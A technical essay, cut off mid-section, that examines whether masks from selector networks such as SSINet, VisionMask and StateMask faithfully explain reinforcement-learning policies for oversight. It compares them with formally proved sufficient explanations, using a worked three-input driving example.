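# Whether explanations from a network trained to reproduce a policy's choices can be trusted for oversight

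## How one network is trained to explain another

A policy is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. For a self-driving car, the observation may be a camera image and the action a steering angle. For a game-playing program, they may be the screen and a button press. Many policies are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and shift towards those that earn more reward. Such a network can drive well even when the people responsible for it can't say why it turned left at a particular corner, because what it learned is stored as a large set of numerical weights rather than as written rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on ways to make such behaviour understandable.

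One way to explain a policy's choices is to train a second network, called the selector network. It takes the same observation as the policy and outputs a mask, which marks each part of the observation (each pixel, say, or each sensor reading) as kept or removed, or gives each a weight between 0 and 1. Training favours masks that keep little of the observation but enough to recover the policy's action. People then take the kept part, usually shown as a bright region over the image, as the reason for the action, though whether it really is the reason is disputed. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) built such a selector for a simulated car in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*.

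A selector is attractive partly because it is fast. Older methods explain one observation at a time by altering it repeatedly and rerunning the model on each version. A selector needs extra training once, but then explains each observation in a single pass, which Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, considered fast enough for video. It also gives each observation its own explanation, which matters because a list of the inputs that are important on average would be little help to someone asking about one turn at one corner.

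### The training objective

The observation is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the policy is $\pi$, and the selector is $g_\phi$, with trainable weights $\phi$. The mask for $x$ is $m = g_\phi(x)$.

Removing an input turns out to be awkward. A network with $d$ input slots needs $d$ numbers, and nobody can simply leave a slot blank. Something has to go there, and the removal rule says what: a zero, a blurred version of the image, an average, a random draw from data. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 explanation methods that all work by removing inputs and that differ in, among other things, this rule. The choice can change the explanation. If $r_i$ is the replacement for input $i$, the masked input $z$ has components

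$$z_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\, r_i .$$

A weight of 1 leaves the input alone, a weight of 0 swaps it out, and anything between blends the two. (The blending is there for a practical reason. Training works by small adjustments, and a strict yes-or-no choice offers nothing to adjust smoothly.) Some predictor $q$ then receives $z$ and returns an action of its own, and training looks for the selector that minimises

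$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, D\big(\pi(x),\, q(z)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i \Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over observations and $D$ measures how far apart two actions are. For a steering angle, $D$ can be the squared difference; for a choice among a few buttons, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that $q$ gives to the button the policy pressed. So the first term rewards masks from which $q$ can reproduce the policy's action, whether or not that action is correct. For example, if the policy steers into a ditch, $q$ should also steer into the ditch when given a good mask.

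The second term rewards small masks. Without it, the selector can keep every input, which matches the action perfectly but explains nothing (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023, *Explainability as statistical inference*). The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each input kept. With yes-or-no masks and a fixed $q$, the best mask keeps an input only if dropping it would raise the mismatch by $\lambda$ or more. Raising $\lambda$ therefore gives smaller masks, and setting it too high can leave them empty.

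The policy doesn't determine the right penalty $\lambda$ for keeping inputs, so researchers have to choose it. For their image data, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (*Have We Learned to Explain?*, 2021) chose the setting that kept the fewest inputs while accuracy stayed within 5% of a model with the full input. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (*Hide&Seek*, 2026) raise $\lambda$ gradually during training, because a large penalty at the start can trap the selector in a poor solution. L2X (Chen, Song and colleagues, *Learning to Explain*, 2018) has no such penalty and instead keeps the same fixed number of inputs for every observation.

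The first term of the objective compares the policy's action with the predictor's, and the second adds up the weights in the mask. Neither term measures how the policy computed its action.

### Where the masked input goes

So far $q$ could be anything that maps a masked input to an action. The simplest choice is the frozen policy, which is the policy itself with its weights unchanged. Dabkowski and Gal did this with an image classifier, and Shi and colleagues did it with their driving policy. Training then adjusts only the selector, and the network that has to reproduce the action is the one being explained. However, an image with most of the road blacked out may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the policy was trained on, and the policy's response to it may reveal little about how it drives normally. *EXPOSURE* (2026) describes one way round this, which is to train the agent's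 own network on observations with random features masked so that it learns to act without them. That has to be planned before training, and an overseer will often face a policy that somebody else has already finished training.

A second arrangement replaces the frozen policy with a stand-in, a new network that learns to predict the policy's action from masked inputs, and trains it together with the selector. L2X and a similar method, INVASE, work this way. The stand-in trains only on masked inputs, so they are not unfamiliar data for it, as they can be for the frozen policy. But the selector and the stand-in adapt to each other during training, and Jethani and colleagues proved that the choice of which inputs to keep can then reveal the action by itself, an effect they call encoding. *Hide&Seek* keeps the joint training but replaces the removed inputs with random draws from the data, which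 makes it harder for the two networks to develop such a code.

Jethani and colleagues' own remedy, REAL-X, trains the stand-in on random subsets of the inputs. They flip a coin for each input to decide whether to keep it, then train the stand-in to predict the action from the inputs kept. The selector then learns against this stand-in, which is never trained on the selector's masks and so cannot learn a code from them. The two can also train at the same time, as long as the stand-in learns only from the random subsets. Ideally, the stand-in's prediction is what the policy does on average across all observations that agree with the kept values. This is hard to achieve because the stand-in has to handle every possible subset of inputs, and even 20 inputs have more than a million subsets.

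With either kind of stand-in, the policy only supplies the actions to copy. It runs on whole observations, never masked ones. The mask therefore picks out the part of the observation from which the stand-in can work out the policy's action, and any conclusion about the policy itself needs a further argument.

All three arrangements explain one action at a time and leave the policy as opaque as before. A decision tree trained to imitate the policy instead replaces the whole mapping from observations to actions with a series of branching questions that a person can follow. Such trees are the most common readable substitute, with 17 works in Saulières's survey.

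### Which inputs suffice, which are needed, which were used

What people want from an explanation is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects how the policy reached its action. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A bright patch on a lane marking is plausible because people steer by lane markings, whether or not the policy does. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not depend on people's opinions of the explanation. Because an explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses something, they also prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than treat faithfulness as all-or-nothing.

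The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely instead on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts the existing measures by what they check. Some check how well the explanation predicts the model's output, and others check whether it missed an important input or flagged an unimportant one. The selector's objective covers prediction, but whether it also guards against misses and false alarms depends on what "important" means, which is hard to define.

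Imagine a sprinkler that opens when either of two smoke detectors trips, and both have tripped. Either signal is enough to open the sprinkler, but neither is needed, because the other would have opened it anyway. Which signal the controller used depends on its wiring. If it checks the left detector first and stops at the first alarm, it used the left signal.

Sufficiency, then, means that keeping only the selected inputs preserves the action. This is what the first term of the training objective rewards.

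An input can be "needed" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Comprehensiveness is how far support for the action falls when a researcher removes the selected inputs and keeps the rest. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes this using a masked-in image $x \odot m$ and a masked-out image $x \odot (1-m)$, where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and a selector can be trained on either image. Counterfactual necessity involves changing an input rather than removing it. An input is necessary in this sense if the action would have been different had that input been different and all else the same. In the sprinkler example, removing both detectors leaves no support for opening the valve, so the pair scores high on comprehensiveness, but neither detector is counterfactually necessary because the valve would still have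 opened if only one had read differently.

Sufficiency and necessity describe what the system would do under various inputs, whereas use describes what happened inside it on one occasion. Sufficiency and necessity may be good evidence of use, and much of the disagreement over these methods is about how good that evidence is.

Someone overseeing a policy mostly wants to know which inputs it uses, both to catch a policy that does the right thing for the wrong reason and to foresee what it will do when conditions change. Dabkowski and Gal mention testing a classifier on a photograph of a polar bear in snow to find out which parts of the image it relies on. If every bear in the collection stands on snow, a perfect score doesn't show whether the classifier detects bears or snow. Explanations can also help with prediction, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020)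 lists learning a better internal model for future decisions first among people's uses for them. Good test results are a weak substitute for knowing which inputs a policy uses. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that models with nearly identical performance often rely on different inputs, and such models can behave differently as soon as those inputs are no longer correlated.

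An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, so usefulness is a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would make them distrust the wrong answers. But the highlights are random, so they don't show what the model relied on.

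### A driving policy with three inputs

Nobody can look up what a real neural network used to make a choice, so it helps to have a policy small enough to write out in full, where this is known from the start.

This one has three inputs, each either 0 or 1. $S$ is 1 if a road-works sign is present. $A$ is 1 if the temporary yellow line bends left, and $B$ is 1 if the permanent white line bends left. The policy reads $S$ first. If $S = 1$ it reads $A$ and follows the yellow line; if $S = 0$ it reads $B$ and follows the white line. It steers left ($Y = 1$) if the line it follows bends left, and otherwise it does not ($Y = 0$). In symbols,

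$$Y = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } S = 1,\\ B & \text{if } S = 0. \end{cases}$$

| $S$ (sign) | $A$ (yellow line) | $B$ (white line) | Inputs the policy reads | $Y$ (steers left) |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $S$, $B$ | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | $S$, $B$ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $S$, $B$ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $S$, $B$ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $S$, $A$ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $S$, $A$ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $S$, $A$ | 1 |
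| 1 | 1 | 1 | $S$, $A$ | 1 |

$S$ is a switch input, meaning that it determines which other inputs matter. Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate on cold days, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm ones. Temperature matters every day, but only because it determines which drinks affect profit. Jethani and colleagues call such inputs control flow features and expect them to be common in real data. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal level means that heart imaging is relevant to judging a patient's risk, while a normal one may point to a chest X-ray instead.

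The last row, $S = A = B = 1$, is the case to explain. The sign was up, both lines bent left, and the policy steered left. It read $S$ and $A$ but never $B$. Where a calculation needs probabilities, we assume the three inputs are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2, so the eight rows are equally likely.

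## The view that a mask which preserves the policy's actions shows what it used

A real driving network is too large to write out in full, so researchers have to infer what it used from how it behaves. The most direct way is to black out most of the camera image, run the same frozen network on what is left, and see whether it steers the same way. If it does, the visible part was enough for the network to choose that action without the rest. Shi and colleagues reasoned this way about their selector, SSINet (self-supervised interpretable network). They wrote that when the actions stay the same, the highlighted features "constitute most evidence for the agent's decisions".

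There are good reasons to hold this view. The policy being explained must itself reproduce the action from the masked input, whereas L2X and INVASE train a separate network that could reach the same answer in a different way. Nobody has to decide in advance what the policy ought to look at. The method applies to bad driving as well as good, since Shi and colleagues count an agent as interpretable even when it acts badly, as long as the explanation gives the real reasons. They wanted explanations to represent the intrinsic reasons for a decision and to make sense to a layperson. The first of these aims is a standard of faithfulness, so it is fair to judge the method by it.

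### How SSINet works

Shi and colleagues ask for two properties in a mask. The first is maximum behaviour resemblance, which means the policy should act almost the same on the masked image as on the whole one at every step of an episode. The second is minimum region retaining, which means the mask should keep as little of the image as possible.

Training has two stages. The first produces the policy itself, by ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy has a feature extractor, which compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, and an action predictor, which turns that grid into an action. Shi and colleagues then let the finished policy run and record 50,000 pairs of observation and action. In the second stage they freeze the policy and train the selector on those pairs. For a batch of $N$ observations $x^{(n)}$ with masks $m^{(n)}$, the loss is

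$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[\, \tfrac{1}{2}\big\| \pi(m^{(n)} \odot x^{(n)}) - \pi(x^{(n)}) \big\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \big\| m^{(n)} \big\|_1 \Big].$$

This is the general objective from the previous section. It uses the squared difference as the mismatch and the frozen policy as the predictor, and it replaces whatever the mask removes with zero, or black. This causes trouble in games whose important objects are already black. The second term is an L1 penalty. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.04.

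The selector also has two halves, an encoder that compresses the image and a decoder that expands the result into a full-sized mask. SSINet uses the policy's own feature extractor as the encoder. The extractor stays frozen, so only the decoder learns. According to Shi and colleagues, this speeds up training, reduces overfitting and keeps the mask compatible with the agent. But sharing features with the policy doesn't guarantee that the mask shows what the policy uses, because the extractor can compute a feature that the action predictor ignores, and the decoder can still use it.

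### What the tests measured

The main test used Duckietown, a simulator in which a small car drives around a toy town. The policy receives a 120-by-160-pixel colour image and sets the car's speed and steering angle. It earns reward for staying near the centre of the right-hand lane and pointing along it. Shi and colleagues trained it on one map and evaluated it on ten, which differ in route and scenery. They also ran tests on several Atari 2600 games.

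The masks look sensible. In the driving images they keep the white edge line and the yellow dashed line, and in Tennis they keep the players, the net and the ball. When Shi and colleagues raised $\lambda$, the bright regions shrank towards the inner sides of the lane lines and the nearer stretches of road. The policy chose almost the same actions from the masked images as from the full ones.

SSINet was compared with older methods by training new policies on only the pixels each method's mask had kept. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on SSINet's pixels scored 2755 on average over five training runs. Pixels from a perturbation method, which blurs patches of the image and measures how the output changes, gave 1741. Pixels from a gradient method, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each pixel, gave 820. The order was the same in Seaquest (2357, 1830 and 836) and Space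 Invaders (740, 563 and 298).

These large gaps show that SSINet's masks preserve much more of what a player needs. But the player in this test is a new network, which learns to use whatever the mask leaves visible, whether or not the original policy used it. A mask that showed every useful object on the screen would score very well even if the original policy used only half of them.

A second test compared the quality of the masks with the masked policy's return (its total reward over an episode). Shi and colleagues marked the right edge line and the centre dashed line by hand as the "true" features, then scored each mask on how much of those lines it kept and how much of the background it removed. They varied $\lambda$ to obtain many masks for the same policy. The product of the two scores accounted for 50% to 76% of the variation in return, depending on the map. Background removal alone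 accounted for less than 9%.

However, the "true" features were chosen partly because people use them to drive, so the scores measure agreement with human expectations, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. All the masks also explain the same policy, and what that policy uses on whole images doesn't change with the mask. The correlation therefore shows that this policy drives better when it sees the lane lines and little else, but not which mask most accurately describes how it drives when it sees everything.

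### A causal definition, and what remains of it after training

The same group soon tried to give the idea a causal basis. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adapts Granger causality, a notion from economics in which one series of events causes another if the first helps predict the second. In the adapted version, a set of features causes a policy's actions if the policy chooses actions closer to the optimal one with those features than without them.

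Let $a_t$ be the policy's action at time $t$ given everything, $a_t^{-K}$ its action with the features $K$ removed, and $a_t^*$ the optimal action. Leaving aside an optional term for the policy's estimate of future reward, the contribution of $K$ is

$$\Delta(K) = \sum_t \gamma^t \big[\, D(a_t^*, a_t^{-K}) - D(a_t^*, a_t) \,\big],$$

where $D$ is a distance between actions and $\gamma$ is a number that gives later steps less weight. If $\Delta(K)$ is positive, removing $K$ takes the policy further from the optimal actions. The 2021 paper then defines its target, a set of causal features $C$, by requiring $\Delta(K) > 0$ for every non-empty part $K$ of $C$. This is a demanding condition. Every part of the highlighted region, however small, has to make the actions worse when it goes.

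The trouble is that nobody knows the optimal action, so nobody can compute $\Delta$. The paper gets round this by turning to the features outside $C$, which we can call $N$, and asking that they contribute nothing, or $\Delta(N) \le 0$. Since $D$ is a distance, it obeys the triangle inequality: going from $a_t^*$ to $a_t^{-N}$ directly is never longer than going by way of $a_t$. Therefore

$$\Delta(N) \;\le\; \sum_t \gamma^t\, D(a_t^{-N}, a_t).$$

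The right-hand side no longer contains the optimal action, only the mismatch between the policy's actions on the masked input and on the whole input. If training brings that mismatch to zero, the removed features cannot have been contributing.

The derivation is correct, but it drops both the optimal action and the requirement on $C$. The training loss is the mismatch above minus $\beta \sum_i (1 - m_i)$, which rewards removing as much as possible. For $d$ pixels, $\sum_i (1 - m_i) = d - \sum_i m_i$, so subtracting $\beta$ times this sum is the same as adding SSINet's penalty, $\beta \sum_i m_i$, up to a constant. The new loss covers whole episodes and can include the estimate of future reward, but it still rewards matching behaviour with a small mask. Nothing in it tests whether removing a highlighted feature from the full image would change anything.

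The penalty on mask size does bring back some necessity, as a defender could point out, because a small mask has no room for pixels that don't affect the action. But the pixels it keeps are necessary only in the masked image, where everything else has already been removed. In the sprinkler example, a mask that keeps one detector's signal is as small as it can be, and removing that signal from the masked input would keep the valve shut. In the actual event, the other detector would have opened it. The loss is also the same whichever detector the mask keeps, so the mask could keep the right-hand one even though the controller stopped at the left.

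Under this definition, an input that makes the policy's actions worse has a negative $\Delta$, so, oddly, it doesn't count as a cause, however strongly it changes the steering. The trained version is stricter, since matching the actions exactly would require keeping any input that changes them.

The 2021 selector performed similarly to SSINet, but somewhat better. New policies trained on the pixels it selected scored 2903 in Enduro, compared with 2369 for SARFA, a newer perturbation method. Its episode-long objective also matched the original behaviour over time more closely than two objectives that treat each step separately.

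One experiment did test what the policy depended on. The policy sees the last four frames of the game, and Shi and colleagues blanked out parts of chosen frames. Blanking any one of the three earlier frames hardly affected its performance. Blanking the latest frame hurt more, and blanking the last three or all four brought the policy close to collapse. This is good evidence that the policy uses several frames at once, and it comes from intervening on the policy's input rather than from the selector's training. But the blanked areas included background as well as moving objects, so Shi and colleagues had to rule out the background as the cause. They pointed out that the policy earned at least as much when it saw only the highlighted features.

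### Why the masked policy earned more

SSINet had already produced this result. In Duckietown, the policy earned a higher average return with the mask than without it on nine of the ten maps. The exception was a winding route through a town. Shi and colleagues concluded that the masks keep the information relevant to the task and filter out the rest.

The scenery is probably irrelevant to the task, since trees and ponds have no bearing on keeping to a lane, but that doesn't mean the policy ignores it. The network's weights are the same with and without the mask, so if blacking out the scenery never changed an action, the car would follow the same path and earn the same reward either way, apart from chance. Chance isn't a very good explanation, because if each map were a coin toss, nine or more out of ten would favour the mask only about 1% of the time. (The maps are five routes in two versions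 each, so they aren't fully independent, and each average covers just 15 episodes.) More likely, the removed pixels had been affecting the steering, mostly for the worse. The black pixels may have helped, rather than the scenery having hurt, but in either case the steering depends on what is in that part of the image.

Shi and colleagues' own analysis also suggests this. They compared policies trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms and attributed the weaker driving of two to background information, which those policies' masks had kept in large amounts. They also describe a corner beside a lake and grassland, unlike anything on the training map, where the mask shifted from the white edge line to the lake and grass and the car got stuck. Here the mask revealed a policy responding to the wrong thing, which counts in the method's favour. On the nine maps, though, scenery that the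 mask left out also seems to have affected the driving.

A policy can use an input that is irrelevant to the task, so calling an input "irrelevant" doesn't make clear whether the policy uses it. An overseer wants to know about such inputs, and a mask that filters them out makes the policy look more sensible than it is.

The three-input policy shows how this can happen. The example uses the first objective from the previous section with the frozen policy, zeros for removed inputs, yes-or-no masks, squared difference for the mismatch and $\lambda = 0.6$. A wrong action then adds 1 to the objective, and each kept input adds 0.6. In seven of the eight rows, the best mask keeps at most one input and reproduces the action. The exception is $S = 1$, $A = 1$, $B = 0$, where the sign is up and only the yellow line bends left. Reproducing the left turn there requires keeping both $S$ and $A$, which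 adds 1.2. Keeping no inputs adds only 1 for the wrong action, so the best mask removes them all and the masked policy doesn't turn.

Now suppose that the road crew has left but its sign and yellow line remain, so the right course is always the white line. The original policy is right in six of the eight rows and the masked policy in seven. The mask has improved the driving by hiding the two inputs that sent the original policy the wrong way. In the row to explain, where all three inputs are 1, the best mask keeps only $B$, the one input that the original policy did not use in that row. The mask still preserves the left turn because this policy treats a zero in place of the sign as "no sign".

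The best defence of SSINet is that return is a poor measure of how far two policies differ. Small differences in action can compound over an episode, because each one changes the next image the policy receives. A car that points one degree to the side is about 17 centimetres off its line after ten metres. The scenery might therefore affect each steering decision only slightly and still produce a clear gap in total reward. Shi and colleagues also said that the mask shows most of the evidence, not all of it. The penalty $\lambda$ trades small mismatches for smaller masks, so the design allows some influence from outside the mask.

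This reply may well be correct. A researcher could test it by measuring the change in action one step at a time, on frames recorded while the original policy was driving, so that changes in steering can't compound. They would repaint only the scenery in each frame and record how far the steering moves, then do the same after altering only the lane lines. If changing the scenery moves the steering only a few per cent as far as changing the lines does, "most of the evidence" is a fair description. If the two effects are of similar size, the mask has left out something that the policy used.

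Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a measurement of this kind in *Embodied Interpretability*, using a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. At each recorded step they blur random parts of the images, run the policy again and credit the squared change in action to the blurred regions. They then calculate what share of the most influential regions lies on background irrelevant to the task. Across 41 simulated tasks, that share correlated at −0.77 with the success rate, meaning that the robot tended to fail more often on tasks where the background influenced it more. (This was the strongest correlation among the five cut-offs they tried for "most influential".) The result suggests that the influence of irrelevant scenery is worth measuring rather than filtering out, although it doesn't prove that the background caused the failures.

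The measurement takes about 5.2 seconds per decision, compared with 0.08 seconds for running the policy once. It also needs an outline of the background, which a simulator supplies exactly but a real camera doesn't. A trained selector's main practical advantage is still that it is far faster.

### Learned masks since then

SSINet is now six years old, and such explanations are no longer usually tested by matching actions alone. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the common practice is to remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and check that performance falls substantially. The companion test is to remove what the explanation marks as unimportant and check that performance hardly changes. By that second standard, SSINet's extra reward counts against the masks, because performance should not rise either. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), which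 introduces a benchmark for explaining policies in an open-world game, treats a tool as inherently faithful only if the policy's decisions confirm its output, as when someone edits the state of the game and observes what the policy does.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents VisionMask, the closest descendant of SSINet. Like SSINet, VisionMask trains a selector through a frozen policy, but its loss has an extra term. This term favors masks for which the policy, given only the part of the image left out, assigns equal probability to every action. The addition addresses the gap in the older objectives, because the loss should now penalize a mask that leaves out a second sufficient clue.

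Across six games and simulators, the masked image led to the same action as the whole image between 88% and 99.6% of the time. In Super Mario Bros., the mask highlighted a piranha plant, and when Zuo and colleagues erased the plant, Mario jumped right instead of moving left. This change in action is better evidence that the policy used the plant than the mask's ability to reproduce the policy's actions alone.

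The extra term's contribution is less clear. Zuo and colleagues also deleted pixels in order of importance and tracked the policy's probability of taking its original action. A lower average means that the mask highlights pixels the policy needed. The average was 23.7% without the extra term and 23.8% with it. It fell to 20.4% only when they added the limit on the mask's area.

Other recent work uses masks for different purposes. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) uses masks to communicate, choosing the one that best lets an observer infer which policy the agent is following. *TransMASK* (2026) builds a learned mask into the policy so that the policy ignores irrelevant inputs. This mask is the same for every observation, because one that varied with the input would give irrelevant information another path into the policy.

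Other work masks time steps instead of pixels. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a network that decides at each step whether to let the policy act or to replace its action with a random one. The network learns to randomise as many steps as it can while keeping the expected total reward the same. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. In Pong, for instance, the paddle can do almost anything while the ball is moving away, but not when the ball is about to arrive.

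StateMask minimises $|\eta(\pi_m) - \eta(\pi)|$, where $\eta$ is expected total reward, $\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi_m$ is the policy with some steps randomised. An increase in reward therefore counts as an error just as a decrease does. Cheng and colleagues also tried maximising the masked policy's reward, but this gave less faithful explanations of policies that weren't well trained. This fits the problem with SSINet's higher returns, because a mask that improves a flawed policy hides the flaw. Over ten games, the reward of StateMask's masked policy differed from the original's by 5% on average and by 15% at most.

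They also tested the explanations by replaying a game up to the stretch marked as most critical, forcing random actions throughout it, and then letting the policy finish. This changed the reward more than doing the same to stretches chosen by three kinds of older method. In a related test, they attacked the policy at the 10% of steps marked as most important. This cut its win rate in Pong by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 when the best older method chose the steps.

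StateMask, however, has a different purpose from SSINet. It finds when the policy's choice mattered to the outcome, but does not identify what in the observation led to that choice. Equal total reward is also a looser condition than equal behaviour. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss steps whose good and bad effects cancel out.

Researchers have mostly used these critical steps to improve policies rather than to audit them. *RICE* (2024) uses them to get past points where training has stalled. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), critical states picked by a language model led to better refinements than those picked by StateMask, the baseline. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025), a successor for several agents, trains the policies and masks together and lets the agents share the states they have found. This may help them learn, but it means the method doesn't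 explain a policy that has already been trained.

The evidence for its explanations is also hard to interpret. When Maliha and Hougen randomised the critical steps in Pong, reward fell by 15% with their method and 12% with StateMask. They write that a larger fall means the method found more important steps, which would favour theirs, but then praise their method for showing the smallest degradation.

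For agents built on language models, *CARL* (2025) measures a step's importance without a mask network. It resamples the agent's action at that step and records how much the final reward varies. Of 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks, more than half had almost no effect on the outcome, and about a tenth had a large effect.

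## The view that sufficiency counts only when it is proved

On the formal view, a set of inputs explains an action only if someone can prove that the action stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. Showing that a mask works when the hidden pixels are black doesn't prove this, because the policy might have acted differently if they had been filled with something else. In the three-input policy, for example, the mask that kept only $B$ would have failed if a 1 had replaced the sign and a 0 had replaced the yellow line.

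Let $E$ be a set of inputs and $x$ the observation to explain. Then $E$ is sufficient if

$$\text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{D}: \quad x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in E \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(x') = \pi(x).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of observations the proof covers. It may contain every possible observation, including combinations the policy will never meet. It may instead contain only observations in which each input stays within a stated range, as in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), or close to its actual value.

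The whole observation is always sufficient, so the interesting sufficient sets are small. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any member makes it insufficient. Researchers also call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation, a sufficient reason or a PI-explanation, names that *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) treats as equivalent. A minimal set need not be the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small classifier in which one input alone guarantees the answer, and so do two other inputs together. The pair is minimal because neither of its inputs is enough alone, but it is twice the size of the smallest sufficient set.

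Under a looser version, the action need only stay the same with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the other inputs are drawn at random. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes this from "baseline" sufficiency, which tests a single fixed replacement for the other inputs, as SSINet does with black. In the row to explain, keeping only $B$ preserves the left turn with probability 3/4. Keeping $S$ as well lowers this to 1/2, because the sign is then always up, and the policy ignores the white line when the sign is up. So adding an input to a probably sufficient set can make it no longer probably sufficient. This can't happen to a set that is proved sufficient, because fixing more inputs only leaves fewer cases to check.

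### Removing inputs one at a time

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient set of input features uses a verifier, a program that either proves that a network chooses the same action over a whole set of inputs or finds an input that changes the action. The search starts with every feature in the set. For each feature in turn, the verifier checks whether the others still in the set guarantee the action without it. If they do, the search drops that feature for good, and otherwise keeps it. One pass is enough, because a feature that the proof needed when the set was larger will still be needed when the set is smaller.

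For the driving policy at $S = A = B = 1$, suppose the search tries the sign first:

1. Without $S$, the set is $\{A, B\}$. Both lines bend left, so the policy turns left whichever one it follows, and $S$ goes.
2. Without $A$, only $B$ is left. The case $S = 1$, $A = 0$ gives no left turn, so $A$ stays.
3. Without $B$, only $A$ is left. The case $S = 0$, $B = 0$ gives no left turn, so $B$ stays.

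The result is $\{A, B\}$. If the search tries $B$ first, it drops $B$ and ends with $\{S, A\}$. These are the only two minimal sufficient sets, and the search always keeps $A$ and drops whichever of $S$ and $B$ it tries first. Whether the explanation mentions the sign therefore depends on the order in which the inputs are listed.

The search also can't save time by checking $S$ and $B$ separately and then dropping both. Either can be dropped if the other is kept, but $A$ alone is not sufficient. Boumazouza and colleagues point out this problem, and also that choosing the order is circular, because a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which the explanation was supposed to reveal.

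### What a proof costs

For neural networks, answering a single question to the verifier is an NP-complete problem, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Finding a minimal set takes one question per input, but finding the smallest set is much harder. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, finding the smallest set that holds throughout a range is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. This class contains problems of the form "is there a set such that, for all values of the rest, the action stays the same?" Under standard assumptions, the number of questions would still grow exponentially in the worst case even if the verifier answered each one instantly.

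Relaxing the problem doesn't make it much easier. With a single fixed replacement, finding the smallest set is still NP-complete, and the probabilistic version is even harder. Finding a set guaranteed to be at most $d^{0.49}$ times as large as the smallest, where $d$ is the number of inputs, is as hard as the original range problem. For 10,000 pixels, that factor is about 91. These are worst-case results, so a rough method may still do well on a particular network, but this isn't guaranteed.

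The reinforcement-learning policies that researchers have explained this way are therefore small. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) explained the policies of a navigation robot, which has nine inputs, and an agent that moves around a grid, which has eight. They explained whole runs rather than single actions. In one eight-step run on the grid, some of the agent's location readings at the start and one reading at the sixth step, five readings in total, were enough to determine its entire route.

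Explaining a run as a whole gives smaller sets of readings because each step limits what the agent can observe at the next. For the grid, explaining each step separately and pooling the results gave sets that averaged 34 readings. Carrying the limits forward reduced the average to 18, and both approaches took about a second.

To find the smallest sets, they first looked for groups of inputs whose change could alter an action. A sufficient set must contain at least one member of every such group. In the driving example, changing $A$ alone can stop the left turn, and so can changing $S$ and $B$ together, so a sufficient set needs $A$ and either $S$ or $B$. On the grid, this method reduced the average set to 7 readings and took 39 seconds. Popular explanation methods that don't use proofs were faster but often returned sets that were not sufficient.

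Explanations can now be proved sufficient for image classifiers, with limits. For each pixel, Boumazouza and colleagues calculate a cap on how far it could push the network towards another answer. If the caps for a batch of pixels add up to no more than the network's margin, the whole batch can be removed together. On one traffic-sign network, this left 322 pixels on average and took 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels and 185 seconds for the best earlier method. They also produced explanations proved sufficient for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

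However, 322 pixels is a lot to show someone as a reason, and the proof holds only when each of the other pixels varies by at most 0.01, so it covers slight changes in brightness but not a different scene. If the range is so narrow that nothing within it can change the answer, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation lists no inputs. An overseer who wants to know what the car would have done without the road-works sign needs a range wide enough to include a road with no sign.

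Guarantees would be easier to prove for a simpler copy of the network, but Boumazouza and colleagues note that they need not hold for the original. A guarantee proved for a stand-in predictor therefore may not apply to the policy.

### Models that make exact answers feasible

The alternative is to deploy a model whose structure makes proofs cheap. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results:

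$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i(x_i).$$

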